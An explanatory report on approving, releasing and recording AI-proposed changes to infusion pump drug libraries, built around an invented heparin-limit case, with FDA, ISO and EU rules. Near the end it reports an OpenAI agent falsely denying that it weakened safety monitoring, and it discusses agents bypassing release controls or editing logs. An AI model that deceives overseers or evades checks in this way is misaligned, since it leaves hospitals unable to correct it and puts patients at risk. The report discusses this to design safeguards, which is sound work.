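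A person can't approve each action beforehand when there is no time to react. RAPS' chapter gives the example of an eye surgery robot, where a surgeon trying to intervene might have too little information and respond too slowly. The author thinks the most effective supervision in such cases is continuous oversight combined with periodic review of results, for individual patients or groups of them. Closed-loop insulin pumps are another such case.

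*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the related legal argument that a person who rubber-stamps each decision provides no meaningful oversight, and that a prepared supervisor who is outside the process and can actually intervene may protect people better.

A more radical argument is that human review worsens the results of good AI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, who cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combining humans and AI improved results when the humans were better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and nearly all its evidence comes from written cases and simulations. BMJ Digital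 Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises the same possibility but concedes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

Current models are stronger than the ones in those comparisons, so the argument will probably apply to more tasks over time. It doesn't yet apply to the heparin agent, because nobody has shown that AI sets hard limits better than pharmacists do. A pharmacist may also know things that aren't in the logs, such as a cardiology ward's plan to change its protocol next month. Speed isn't a reason to skip approval either, since the pharmacist has days to decide.

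Retrospective review also needs a measurable result. Glucose readings provide one for an insulin pump, but raising a hard limit silences the alerts that might reveal a mistake. The hospital should still review changes afterward, but that can't replace checking them beforehand.

### What accountability requires beyond a signature

For human approval to be meaningful, a hospital has to divide responsibility according to who controls what. The pharmacist can fairly be held accountable for a judgement on evidence that was available and that they had time to read. A named executive should be accountable for what access the agent has, how many proposals it may send and how many staff review them, because the pharmacist can't control these things. The contract should make the agent's supplier liable for its software, with a liability cap closer to the cost of an injury than to the price of a licence.

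The hospital should also measure whether its reviewers catch errors. It could add deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with a technical block on their release, and count how many the pharmacists reject. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the pharmacists caught all of 20 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 14% of errors of that kind. That limit still isn't very reassuring for a drug like heparin, but the hospital would learn much more from this test than from 20 signed approvals.

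Poor results should be blamed on the arrangement before they are blamed on the pharmacists. If reviewers miss half the planted errors, the executive can reduce the number of proposals, give the reviewers better evidence or remove the agent's access. An executive who sees those results and changes nothing would be in much the same position as Park was after the letter about Philadelphia.

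## How should a change be authorised and released?

A hospital executive who limits what an AI agent can access and a pharmacist who signs its proposals need a procedure. Manufacturers already have one because the law requires them to control every design change, including changes that don't need a regulator's permission. Hospitals mostly rely on local practice and voluntary standards.

### What manufacturers must do for every change

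The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024), which took effect on 2 February 2026, requires manufacturers of Class II and III devices, and of Class I devices automated with software, to follow clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, which covers design and development. If a manufacturer doesn't comply, its device counts as adulterated even if it works properly, and the FDA can act against the person responsible.

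Under clause 7.3.9, a company must review and verify a design change, validate it where appropriate, and approve it before putting it into effect. Verification checks the change against its specification, while validation checks that the device still does its job for its users. According to Clerkin, Martin and colleagues (2017) in *Comparison of 21 CFR Part 820 to ISO 13485:2016*, the review must assess how much the change matters for function, performance, usability, safety and intended use. It must also evaluate the effect on products already delivered, which for a software release means the pumps now running on patients.

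The standard also requires companies to test a device while connected to any other medical devices it is meant to work with. Tandem's faulty app drained the pump's battery, a problem that a long enough test with a pump connected might have exposed but a test on a phone alone would not have.

ISO 14971 sets out how to judge risk. The company identifies the hazards a change could create, estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and reduces any risk that is too high. It then checks whether the remedy has created a new hazard. Making an alarm less sensitive, for example, gives nurses fewer false alarms to ignore but means more real emergencies are missed. The company continues to monitor risks after release.

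For software, most companies follow IEC 62304, an international standard that the FDA recognises. Under the standard, developers may alter controlled software only in response to an approved change request. They must work out which earlier tests the change requires them to repeat, verify the result, and keep a record linking the request, the approval and the altered code. An AI coding agent that was asked to adjust an alarm and also tidied up an unrelated function would break the first rule, even if the tidying was correct.

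Security updates have a separate legal basis. Since March 2023, section 524B of the US device statute has required companies applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet to show how they will find vulnerabilities and supply patches, and to list the device's software components.

FDA inspectors check change control under a programme called *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026). It is one of the programme's six main areas, according to *FDA inspections under QMSR*, a guide from Greenlight Guru, which sells quality management software. But inspectors usually arrive after a change has gone out, so the manufacturer's own staff have to catch any faults before release.

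### Validating an AI tool that prepares changes

Manufacturers must also validate the software they use to run their quality systems. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a version from September 2025, explicitly includes AI tools. The amount of testing depends on whether a function is "high process risk", which means its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety, even if the failure is unlikely.

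The FDA recommends judging each function of a tool separately. Suppose a pump company uses an AI tool for four jobs. Routing change requests to the right people is generally not high risk. Tracking trends in data that the company considers essential to device safety is generally high risk, as is deciding, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. The FDA doesn't list drafting the change itself in either category, and its rating would depend on what happens to the draft next.

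In two of the FDA's examples, software automatically orders manufacturing materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is high if the software also checks the materials, but not if a qualified person checks them before use, because a mix-up then shouldn't reach patients.

The restocking example works because the checker can look at the material itself. A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of its own draft is less able to catch mistakes, so a company should test its reviewers with planted errors before it uses their checks to justify a lower rating.

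For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests, in which the tester follows written steps and compares the result with the expected one. For other functions, companies can use unscripted methods such as "error guessing", where experienced testers try whatever has caused trouble before. Generative AI probably needs both, and because its answers vary, testers should run each scripted case many times.

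The guidance has two gaps that affect the heparin agent. It doesn't cover software that is itself a medical device, which has its own validation rules, and it is written for manufacturers. A hospital that connects a general-purpose agent to its drug library can use the same method but doesn't have to.

### How hospitals approve drug libraries

Each US hospital decides how to govern its infusion pump drug library. Pharmacy Times (2024) found no set standard, with updates ranging from monthly to yearly or less often. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to name a team responsible for the pumps and define a process for creating, testing and maintaining the library, according to HealthTrust's training course *Pump the Brakes* (2024). The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *Ensure Safe Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, recommends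 making a named committee responsible for all revision requests.

Published accounts describe several versions of this. The trade publication HealthLeaders reported that at Orange Regional, a 383-bed hospital in New York State, clinical pharmacists review each request and two people double-check the revision. At University of Wisconsin Health, a nurse informaticist manages the pump workflows and a pharmacist manages the library. The two, Olson and Bouchard, credit work across several departments with getting more pumps to activate new libraries. Penn Medicine's six hospitals review their limits quarterly. When a drug triggers many alerts, staff look for the cause before changing the library, according to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Continued Optimization of Interoperable Smart Pumps* (2023). Hospitals that publish such accounts are probably more careful than most.

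When Parkview first linked its pumps to electronic patient records, unforeseen server settings and stored messages stopped orders from reaching the pumps. Giuliano and colleagues write that the group then went live one department at a time, so that IT staff could fix faults before the next department joined.

Testing the links between systems can take a lot of work. Before the University of Kentucky's hospitals connected about 4,800 pumps to patient records, staff had to add or update dosing units for more than 1,100 drug entries and then test 1,600 infusion records, according to the university's IT department, UK ITS. A change that looks cosmetic, such as a new unit label, can therefore stop an order from matching the pump.

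Getting the approved file onto the pumps takes effort too. In one pilot at the hospital that Poppe and Eckel studied, staff took a passive approach, and 42% of 1,804 pumps had the new library after a week. The fleet took 22 days to reach the 80% target. The hospital later switched to an active process involving several departments.

IEC 80001-1, a voluntary international standard, covers the part of the process that manufacturers can't control. Under the standard, the organisation that runs a network with medical devices on it should manage the risks of connecting and changing them, and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what. The 2010 edition introduced the "change permit", a document allowing staff to make a specified type of change, within stated limits, without repeating the whole risk assessment. A change permit is similar to a predetermined change control plan, except that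 the hospital approves it instead of the FDA.

### A procedure for changes that an AI proposes

There seems to be no official procedure for releasing a drug limit that an AI agent has proposed. The procedure below combines the manufacturers' rules, IEC 80001-1 and the hospital accounts, with some additions for AI. Each part has a precedent, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

1. **State the change and the reason.** The request gives the old value, the new value, the devices affected and the evidence. It also names the person who is sponsoring the request.
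2. **Classify it.** A person assigns the risk tier, using the most serious harm the change could do.
3. **Test it independently.** Software that the agent can't alter compares the new file with the last approved one and lists every difference. Staff then try the file on spare devices connected to the same systems as the live ones.
4. **Approve it.** A named clinician signs for the value and a named engineer signs for the file and the rollback. Their signatures apply to one exact file, identified by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it.
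5. **Release it in stages.** The approvers write down beforehand how long each stage lasts and what would stop it.
6. **Confirm what each device is running.** A pump that has downloaded a library hasn't necessarily activated it.
7. **Review the result** on a fixed date, against the original baseline.

The agent that proposes a change should not have the credentials to release it. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of Imprivata, argues that each healthcare agent should have its own identity and tightly limited permissions, and that staff should always be able to pause it or revoke its access. The advice suits Imprivata's business, but hospitals already control their human staff's access in much the same way.

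The heparin agent would be able to read logs and write to a draft folder. It shouldn't work through a pharmacist's account, because the library server couldn't then distinguish the agent's actions from the pharmacist's. The hospital also has to close indirect routes to releasing changes. If an agent can't publish a file but can add one to a folder that another program publishes every night, it can in effect release changes.

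A simple program that compares two files line by line is more useful for testing a change than a second copy of the same AI model. The second copy is not an independent tester because it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

The next table sorts changes into tiers. It leaves out the dose adjustments that a closed-loop device makes within its authorised bounds, because those don't need separate approval.

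| Change | Who approves | What AI or other software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches no live device, such as a draft library | Nobody beforehand | All of it, in a test area |
| Routine and covered by a change permit, such as a new bag size with the same concentration and dose limits | Library pharmacist and a second checker | AI drafts; separate software tests and sends the signed file on schedule |
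| Alters a hard limit or removes a drug | Committee for the value; pharmacist and engineer for the file | AI analyses and drafts; separate software tests and may pause a release; a person starts each stage |
| Alters the device's software or approved range | Manufacturer, and the regulator or certifier where the law requires; then the hospital's pharmacist and engineer | AI drafts and tracks versions; a person starts each stage |
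| Urgent correction or security patch | On-call pharmacist and engineer; committee reviews it within days | AI raises the alarm and drafts; a person starts each stage |

In the third tier, software may pause a release by itself but not start one, because pausing usually exposes fewer patients to the change. A pause can still cause harm, since a half-finished release leaves two sets of limits in use on the wards. A person should therefore decide quickly whether to resume the release or roll it back.

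### The heparin proposal from start to finish

The agent asks to raise the heparin hard limit from 25 to 30 on all 2,000 pumps. It states the change clearly, but the reason it gives, a count of alerts, is poor because the count doesn't show why the alerts happened. The pharmacist who sponsors the request therefore checks the raw logs.

Some pump logs are detailed enough to show mistakes that staff corrected before the infusion began. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* studied such mistakes using logs from 2,044 pumps at a large hospital in Riyadh. The logs recorded cancelled infusions and how the user resolved each alert.

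In the invented hospital group, three months of logs contain 240 hard-limit alerts for heparin:

| What the nurse did next | Alerts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a lower dose, after first entering more than 30 | 130 | Entry error that either limit would block |
| Entered a lower dose, after first entering between 25 and 30 | 26 | Entry error that only the old limit blocks |
| Ran the original dose as a basic infusion | 54 | Limit too low for what the doctor ordered |
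| Cancelled and entered nothing else | 30 | Unclear |

About 65% of the alerts look like entry errors. The limit was mostly doing its job, and the agent had read its success as a fault. Most of those errors would have hit a limit of 30 as well, so the danger lies in the 26 that wouldn't. (With 100 pumps running heparin, that is about 0.12 errors per 1,000 pump-hours, an eighth of the rate assumed in the earlier calculation.)

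The 54 basic infusions are still a problem because they had no limit. The pharmacist finds that 45 of them came from cardiac intensive care, where a new protocol allows doses of up to 27. The agent couldn't have determined this from the alerts.

The pharmacist rewrites the request so that the hard limit rises to 27 in cardiac intensive care only, and a soft limit stays at 25. Two of the 26 errors happened in that unit at doses of 27 or less. The pharmacist's version would therefore let through two such errors every three months to deal with 45 basic infusions, while the agent's version would have let through 26 to deal with 54. The pharmacist's version also falls within the 10% cap on increases.

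The change still affects a hard limit, so it goes to the committee. The comparison program confirms that the file differs from the approved one in only one rule. Staff enter doses of 26, 27 and 28 on spare pumps, which give a warning at 26 and 27 and block 28. They also send a test order from the patient record system to check that the units match.

Staff also load the file 60 times, across every version of the pump software in use, because a correct library can still disable a pump. If every load succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of loads fail, which could still mean nearly 100 blank screens across 2,000 pumps.

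The committee approves the value, and the pharmacist and a biomedical engineer sign for the file. Staff send the file first to 100 idle pumps and restart each one before it goes back to a ward, to find out whether the file harms pumps. They don't need to hold back any pumps to find out whether the limit is right, because the new value applies only in one clinical area.

The approvers set three rules for the first four weeks:

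- If any pump fails to restart, the release stops.
- If a patient in the unit receives more than 25 without a matching order, the old limit returns while the pharmacist investigates.
- If nurses still run more than seven heparin doses as basic infusions, the committee reconsiders. At the old rate there would be about 14.

Four weeks is long enough to see whether nurses stop bypassing the library, but not to show that the new limit is safe. Only 0.6 entry errors between 25 and 27 are expected in that time, so there is a 54% chance of seeing none. The soft limit therefore stays at 25. Nurses may override the warning, but each override logs an alert that a pharmacist can compare with the order the same day. Raising both limits would have hidden these entries among the ordinary ones.

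Staff then track down the pumps that still have the old library. They start in cardiac intensive care, where a pump that hasn't been updated will block a dose that the protocol allows. If the change had lowered a dangerously high limit, finding every remaining pump would be urgent, and staff might have to take some out of use.

After three months, the committee repeats the log analysis. It compares the results with the original limit of 25, so that it doesn't treat a later request for 29 as just another small step.

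### Urgent security fixes

A serious security flaw leaves little time to authorise and release a change. Section 524B requires manufacturers to patch ordinary known vulnerabilities on a reasonable regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. In 2016 guidance, the FDA suggested that companies tell customers about a flaw that poses an uncontrolled risk within 30 days of learning of it, and supply a tested fix within 60.

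While the hospital waits for the patch or tests it, staff can often cut off an attacker within hours by disconnecting the pumps from the network, since many pumps can go on infusing without it. But staff would then have to enter more by hand. Giuliano and colleagues note that sending orders to the pump electronically removes about 86% of manual keystrokes, and isolated pumps would need those keystrokes again. More typing will lead to more errors, so isolation should last days, not months.

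When the patch arrives, the on-call pharmacist and engineer can approve it without waiting for the committee. They should still test it on spare pumps connected to the hospital's own network and then on a small group of idle pumps, even if each stage lasts only hours. The faulty CrowdStrike file was also an update to a security product, and a short first stage might have contained the damage.

Only a person may classify a change as urgent. Otherwise an agent could move its proposal from the committee's queue to the faster route by describing it as a safety emergency.

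Implants are harder to update safely because a patient can't swap a pacemaker for a spare. Doctors and patients have to weigh the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed against the risk of the update, as they did for a pacemaker firmware update in 2017.

### Does approval cause dangerous delay?

Much of the wait for a change in a hospital has little to do with approval. Parkview updates its library every other month, so a change waits about 30 days on average for the next release once it is ready. Delay can hurt patients, but cutting a week of review from the seven-step procedure would often not get the change to them sooner, because it would still wait for the same release date.

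Peninsula Regional Medical Center in Maryland updated its library twice a month, according to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products. At that rate, the average wait for a correction is about a week, compared with six months at a hospital that updates once a year. Hospitals that want faster corrections should consider updating more often before they remove the pharmacist from the process.

More frequent releases help only if pumps activate each new library quickly enough. At the passive pace that Poppe and Eckel recorded, a hospital releasing twice a month would send out a new library before the previous one had reached 80% of its pumps. It would then have three or more versions on its wards, so it would need to speed up activation before releasing that often.

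Review can also produce changes that staff want. Six health systems in Indianapolis set up a shared process for agreeing on drug limits and had fewer clinically insignificant alerts, according to the abstract in IVTeam's *How to manage smart infusion pump drug libraries*. Their experience balances the heparin example, because the limits in some libraries are in fact wrong.

The objection is strongest for small changes that wait behind large ones. A committee that spends its monthly meeting on changes to bag sizes has less time for changes to heparin settings. Change permits would take the bag sizes off its agenda, but the permits need an expiry date, or the list of permitted changes will grow until it includes something dangerous.

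In an emergency, requiring human approval adds very little delay. Suppose the agent discovers at 3 a.m. that a misplaced decimal point allows ten times the intended dose of a drug. It can page the on-call pharmacist, who can check the entry and approve a correction with the engineer in perhaps half an hour. The corrected library will then take days to reach every pump. Letting the agent release the correction alone would save that half hour, but the pharmacist could use the same time to phone the wards and warn the nurses.

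## What must be recorded, and who must be told?

Months after the hospital group raises its heparin limit, someone may need to know which limit a particular pump had when a patient bled, who approved it, and what the AI agent had read before it proposed a change. Manufacturers have detailed legal duties to record changes and report problems, but hospitals have far fewer. No device rule in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain appears to require a hospital to log changes to its own drug library.

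### What manufacturers have to write down

ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to keep records of each design change, its review and any action that followed. If the manufacturer decides that a change needs no marketing submission, it should keep its written justification with those records.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, add some specific fields. A complaint record must include the device's name and identifier, the date, the complainant's contact details, the nature of the complaint, and any correction or reply. A servicing record must include the date, the work done, any test data and "the individual(s) who serviced the device". Neither list includes the settings in force at the time. The servicing list also fits remote updates badly, because it calls for an individual when the work may be done by a server that updates 2,000 pumps overnight. A careful company would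 record the software that did the work and the person who started the release.

The identifier in these records is the unique device identifier (UDI), which has two parts according to eCFR's *General Provisions* (1997). The first part is the same for every device of one version or model. The second can include the lot, serial number or date of manufacture. Neither part includes the hospital's drug library, so two pumps on the same ward can have correct identifiers but different heparin limits.

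### Electronic records and signatures

When a company keeps an FDA-required record electronically, 21 CFR Part 11 applies. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires systems whose access the company controls to produce a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A later entry may not hide an earlier one, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. The company must also restrict access to authorised individuals and hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures.

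Part 11 also requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An electronic signature is the legal equivalent of an individual's handwritten one, so an AI agent can't sign. How the audit trail rules apply to agents is less clear. The rules cover "operator entries and actions", a phrase from 1997, long before software could open, edit and submit a change request. The sensible reading is that the trail should record an agent's edits under the agent's own identity.

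The FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's provisions on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide. A company must still comply with whichever rule required the record. Part 11 doesn't normally apply to a hospital's library edits, because no FDA rule requires a record of them, but a hospital could reasonably use it as a model.

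### How long records must last

The former US retention rule required manufacturers to keep records for the device's expected life and at least two years from its release for sale (GPO 2013). Clause 4.2.5 of ISO 13485 has replaced it and sets nearly the same minimum. A page from the consultancy Johner Institute still quotes the former rule, and the FDA's 2024 guidance on change control plans cites it, so it is easy to rely on the outdated version.

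| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Quality records, including design changes (ISO 13485, clause 4.2.5) | Manufacturer | The device's lifetime as the manufacturer defines it, and at least two years from release for sale |
| Corrections not reported to the FDA (21 CFR 806.20) | US manufacturer or importer | Two years beyond the device's expected life |
| Adverse event files (21 CFR 803.18) | US manufacturer and hospital | Two years from the event; for the manufacturer, the device's expected life if that is longer |
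| Technical documentation (MDR, Article 10) | EU manufacturer | Ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants |
| Technical documentation for high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |

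Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) reproduces the legal requirement for the logs in the last row. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act gives a minimum list of events to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, not for medical AI systems.

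Article 19 now applies to medical devices from August 2028, although the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official technical standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. A company designing its logs now has to guess what the logging standard will require.

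Six months seems too short a time to keep logs of device changes. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months may therefore be deleting evidence it needs to defend itself.

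### When a change becomes a field correction

Under 21 CFR Part 806, a software change sent over the network and a technician's adjustment on the ward are both corrections. The manufacturer or importer must report the correction to the FDA if it made the change to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the device statute that may present such a risk.

The threshold for a "risk to health" is low. The term covers temporary or reversible harm, and cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. Routine servicing is exempt, but identical repairs to many units don't count as routine servicing, so a company can't classify a fleet-wide fix as maintenance.

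Whether a change counts as a recall or an enhancement depends largely on whether the device was working as promised beforehand. FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of an infusion pump's display software. Enlarging the display because users asked for it is an enhancement, but fixing a display that was failing to show drug settings properly is generally a recall. In another example, raising a blood test's sensitivity from the promised 95% to 98% is an enhancement, but restoring it to 95% after it has slipped to 90% is a recall.

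AI models can get worse in the same way. Suppose a company sells an alarm model that catches 90% of unstable episodes, and changes in hospital practice reduce this to 85%. Retraining the model to reach 90% again would probably be a correction, which the company may have to report even if a predetermined change control plan already lets it retrain without a submission.

Under the guidance, a change that makes a device safer is an enhancement and needs no report if the device broke no rule. But the regulation requires a report of any correction made to reduce a risk to health, with no mention of a violation. Only the regulation is binding, so reporting is the safer choice for a company that changes an alarm to prevent injuries.

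The hospital group's new heparin limit isn't a correction under Part 806, because the hospital is neither the manufacturer nor an importer. If the pump company supplied a starter library with a misplaced decimal point and then sent out a corrected file, it would almost certainly have to report the correction.

### Reports to regulators

A company must report a correction within ten working days of starting it, according to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. The report has to include:

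- the devices' identifiers and how many the correction covers
- the events that led to the correction, and any illness or injury
- the name and address of every customer that received the devices
- copies of all communications about the correction.

If some of this information isn't available yet, the company must explain why and say when it will provide it. Reporting a correction is not an admission that the device hurt anyone.

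The ten working days run from the start of the correction. If a four-week release begins on a Monday, the report is due two weeks later, when much of the fleet may still have the old version. A company that later extends the correction to more lots has another ten working days to amend its report. US quality rules allow a software version to define a lot, so adding pumps that run a different version could require an amendment.

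Reporting duties also cover small corrections. Devine, a consultant, quotes an FDA letter to a company that installed interim software on 16 units at one customer on 7 August 2015. The report was due by 21 August, but the FDA did not hear of the installation until November. The agency classified the action as a Class II recall, the middle grade.

A company must keep a record of any correction it doesn't have to report. The record must include a justification for not reporting the correction, and a designated person must have reviewed that justification. An AI tool could draft the justification but couldn't be the designated person. If another company takes over the device, that company must receive the records and keep them for the rest of the required period.

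21 CFR Part 803 sets separate deadlines for reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers generally have 30 days, but five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. They don't have to report a correction under Part 806 if they have already reported it under Part 803.

US hospitals must also report any death that a device may have contributed to, within ten working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The rule explicitly includes events that result from user error. If a nurse's typing error got past the new heparin limit and the patient died, the hospital would probably have to report the death, but the rule doesn't require it to mention that the limit had changed or that an AI agent had proposed the change.

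The EU calls a reportable correction a field safety corrective action, meaning a step a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. The manufacturer must send users a field safety notice about the action. Unless the matter is urgent, it must also report the action to the national authority before carrying it out and let the authority comment on a draft of the notice. A company with pumps in both markets therefore has to inform European authorities before the first stage of a release, but could inform the FDA up to two weeks after it.

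EU manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain has had the same three deadlines since June 2025. The AI Act adds little for medical devices. Its original text, available in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires separate incident reports for these devices only when fundamental rights are breached, such as through discrimination, and leaves injuries to the device rules.

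### What users should hear about a new version

US rules require a new device identifier when a change results in a new version or model. For AI devices with a change control plan, the FDA also recommends that companies tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and may change. After each update, the company should describe what it changed, how the device now performs and what data it used. It can do this through new instructions or a version history.

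The labelling shouldn't describe a change that the user's version doesn't have yet. If it describes a change the company hasn't made, the device could count as misbranded. During a staged release, a hospital may have two versions in use and need the right instructions for each. The FDA also asks companies how users will see the version number in the device's output, which would help a nurse more than a notice emailed to the purchasing department.

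The agency also asks whether a company that can rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model will do so, and whether it will tell patients and users when the results differ in a way that matters. Rerunning the data could reveal a missed tumour if the software reads scans, but for an alarm the new results would mostly be of historical interest.

Hospitals could do the same for drug libraries. When the heparin limit rises to 27 in cardiac intensive care, the nurses there should know the new limit, the reason for it, and how to check which library a pump is running.

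### A complete record of the heparin change

The next table shows what the hospital group could record for the change it finally made, as of ten days after the release began. The library numbers and pump counts are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator couldn't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identities | UDI, serial number and software version of all 2,000 pumps | Was this patient's pump part of the release? |
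| Old and new values | Hard limit raised from 25 to 27 in cardiac intensive care; soft limit still 25; digital fingerprints of libraries 47 and 48 | Would the old limit have blocked this dose? |
| Reason | 45 basic infusions under a new protocol that allows 27; the agent's original proposal of 30 for every pump | Did the hospital intend to allow this dose? |
| AI version | Supplier, model version and standing instructions | Had the model changed since the hospital last tested it? |
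| AI inputs | The 240 alerts, and every other file or message the agent read | Did the agent have wrong data, or a hidden instruction? |
| AI permissions | Could read logs and write drafts; could not publish | Could the agent have released the change itself? |
| Test results | One rule differs; 60 loads without a failure; 26 and 27 give a warning, 28 is blocked | Was the fault detectable before the release? |
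| Approvers and what they saw | Committee, pharmacist and engineer; the exact pages each opened, and when | Did the approvers have a fair chance of catching the mistake? |
| Time of effect | Activation time for each of 1,900 pumps | Which limit applied when the nurse pressed start? |
| Devices not reached | 62 pumps with the file but not running it; 38 out of contact | Which patients were still on pumps with the old limit? |
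| Rollback state | Library 47 still on the server; date of the last rollback test; no rollback so far | Could staff have restored the old limit, and on which pumps did they? |

No device regulator requires the hospital to keep any of these fields for its own library. The patient's medical record should show the dose the nurse gave, but it won't normally show the limit on the pump.

A manufacturer making a comparable change to its own software would have to record the devices, the change, the tests and the approval. But no regulator specifically requires it to record what the approvers looked at, when each device started using the change, or whether a rollback was ready. In a recall, the FDA expects progress reports with the number of devices corrected, which partly account for the pumps the correction did not reach.

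The largest gap in the records is the agent's version, inputs and permissions. From 2028, logs required by the AI Act may capture some of these, but only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent that a hospital connects to its library may not be one. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that AI in regulated products can be classed as high-risk because of its realistic failure modes as well as its stated purpose. An agent that proposes dose limits has an obvious failure mode, so a supplier takes a risk if it relies on calling the agent an office assistant to keep it out of the high-risk class.

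The library server and the pumps already hold much of the information for these eleven fields, and software could fill in nearly everything except the reason. Recording what the approvers saw would take the most new work, because the hospital would have to save the pages as they appeared that day.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

The record needs more than the agent's own explanation of why it proposed a limit of 30. A language model writes such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the proposal, and it can be false. When one of OpenAI's agents denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, OpenAI knew the denial was false only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done.

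If the hospital has recorded the inputs and the model version, it can test the agent's explanation for a proposal. Suppose the agent's explanation is that it proposed 30 because of alerts across the whole group. Staff run the same version 20 times on the same inputs, and it proposes raising the limit for every pump in 18 of those runs. They then remove the cardiac alerts and run it another 20 times, and it makes that proposal only three times. This shows that the proposal depended mainly on the cardiac alerts, despite the agent's explanation.

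Such a test is possible only while the supplier keeps the old model available, which is another reason to put this in the contract. The hospital should still save the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's own account, because the pharmacist may have relied on it.

### Tampering, wrong clocks and missing pumps

A record of an agent's actions is of little use if the agent can edit it, so the library server and the pumps should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute all the later fingerprints, so the hospital should send the latest one each day to an outside party, such as its auditor. These checks show only whether anyone has changed an entry since the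 system wrote it, not whether the entry was true or whether an event went unlogged.

Clock errors can mislead an investigator even without tampering. If a pump missed the spring clock change, for example, it would run an hour slow. The server might show that the pump activated a new limit at 14:10, while the pump's own log shows a nurse starting heparin at a rate of 26 at 13:40. It would look as if the old limit of 25 had failed to block the dose, and the hospital might report a malfunction. But the nurse actually pressed start at 14:40, under the new limit. A pump that missed the autumn change would run an hour fast, which could hide a real malfunction.

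The best protection is for the pump to store the library version with every infusion, because an investigator can then tell which limit applied without relying on the clocks. The pump alerts in the REMEDI database already include the version. The server should also record the difference between its clock and the pump's each time they connect. Numbering the entries in sequence would reveal any that are missing.

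Pumps that are out of contact need their own status. The hospital doesn't know what the 38 missing pumps are running, so listing them as "old version" would be a guess. One may have activated the new library just before it left on an ambulance. These pumps can log events while offline and send them later, but their memory is limited. If a pump stores 10,000 events and records 200 a day, it starts to overwrite the oldest after 50 days of use, so staff should copy the log from any long-missing pump before putting it back into service.

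### Protecting patients' privacy

A good record of a device change can also reveal a lot about patients. An implant's serial number identifies one person, so the FDA removes such numbers from correction reports before publication when disclosing them would clearly invade someone's privacy. A patient who requests a report can still see everything about their own case except trade secrets and confidential business information.

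For pumps, the privacy risk comes mainly from the agent's inputs. An alert log without names can still identify someone, since there may have been only one patient on heparin in a small unit at 3 a.m. on a given date. Keeping the log longer increases the chance that it leaks, but if the hospital deletes it early, it can no longer test the agent's explanation for a change.

The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by removing names and replacing exact dates with day numbers before the agent reads anything. It then stores the reduced copy the agent read, with a code for each infusion, and keeps the list linking codes to patients in a separate system. An authorised investigator can trace a code to a patient, but the agent and its supplier can't.
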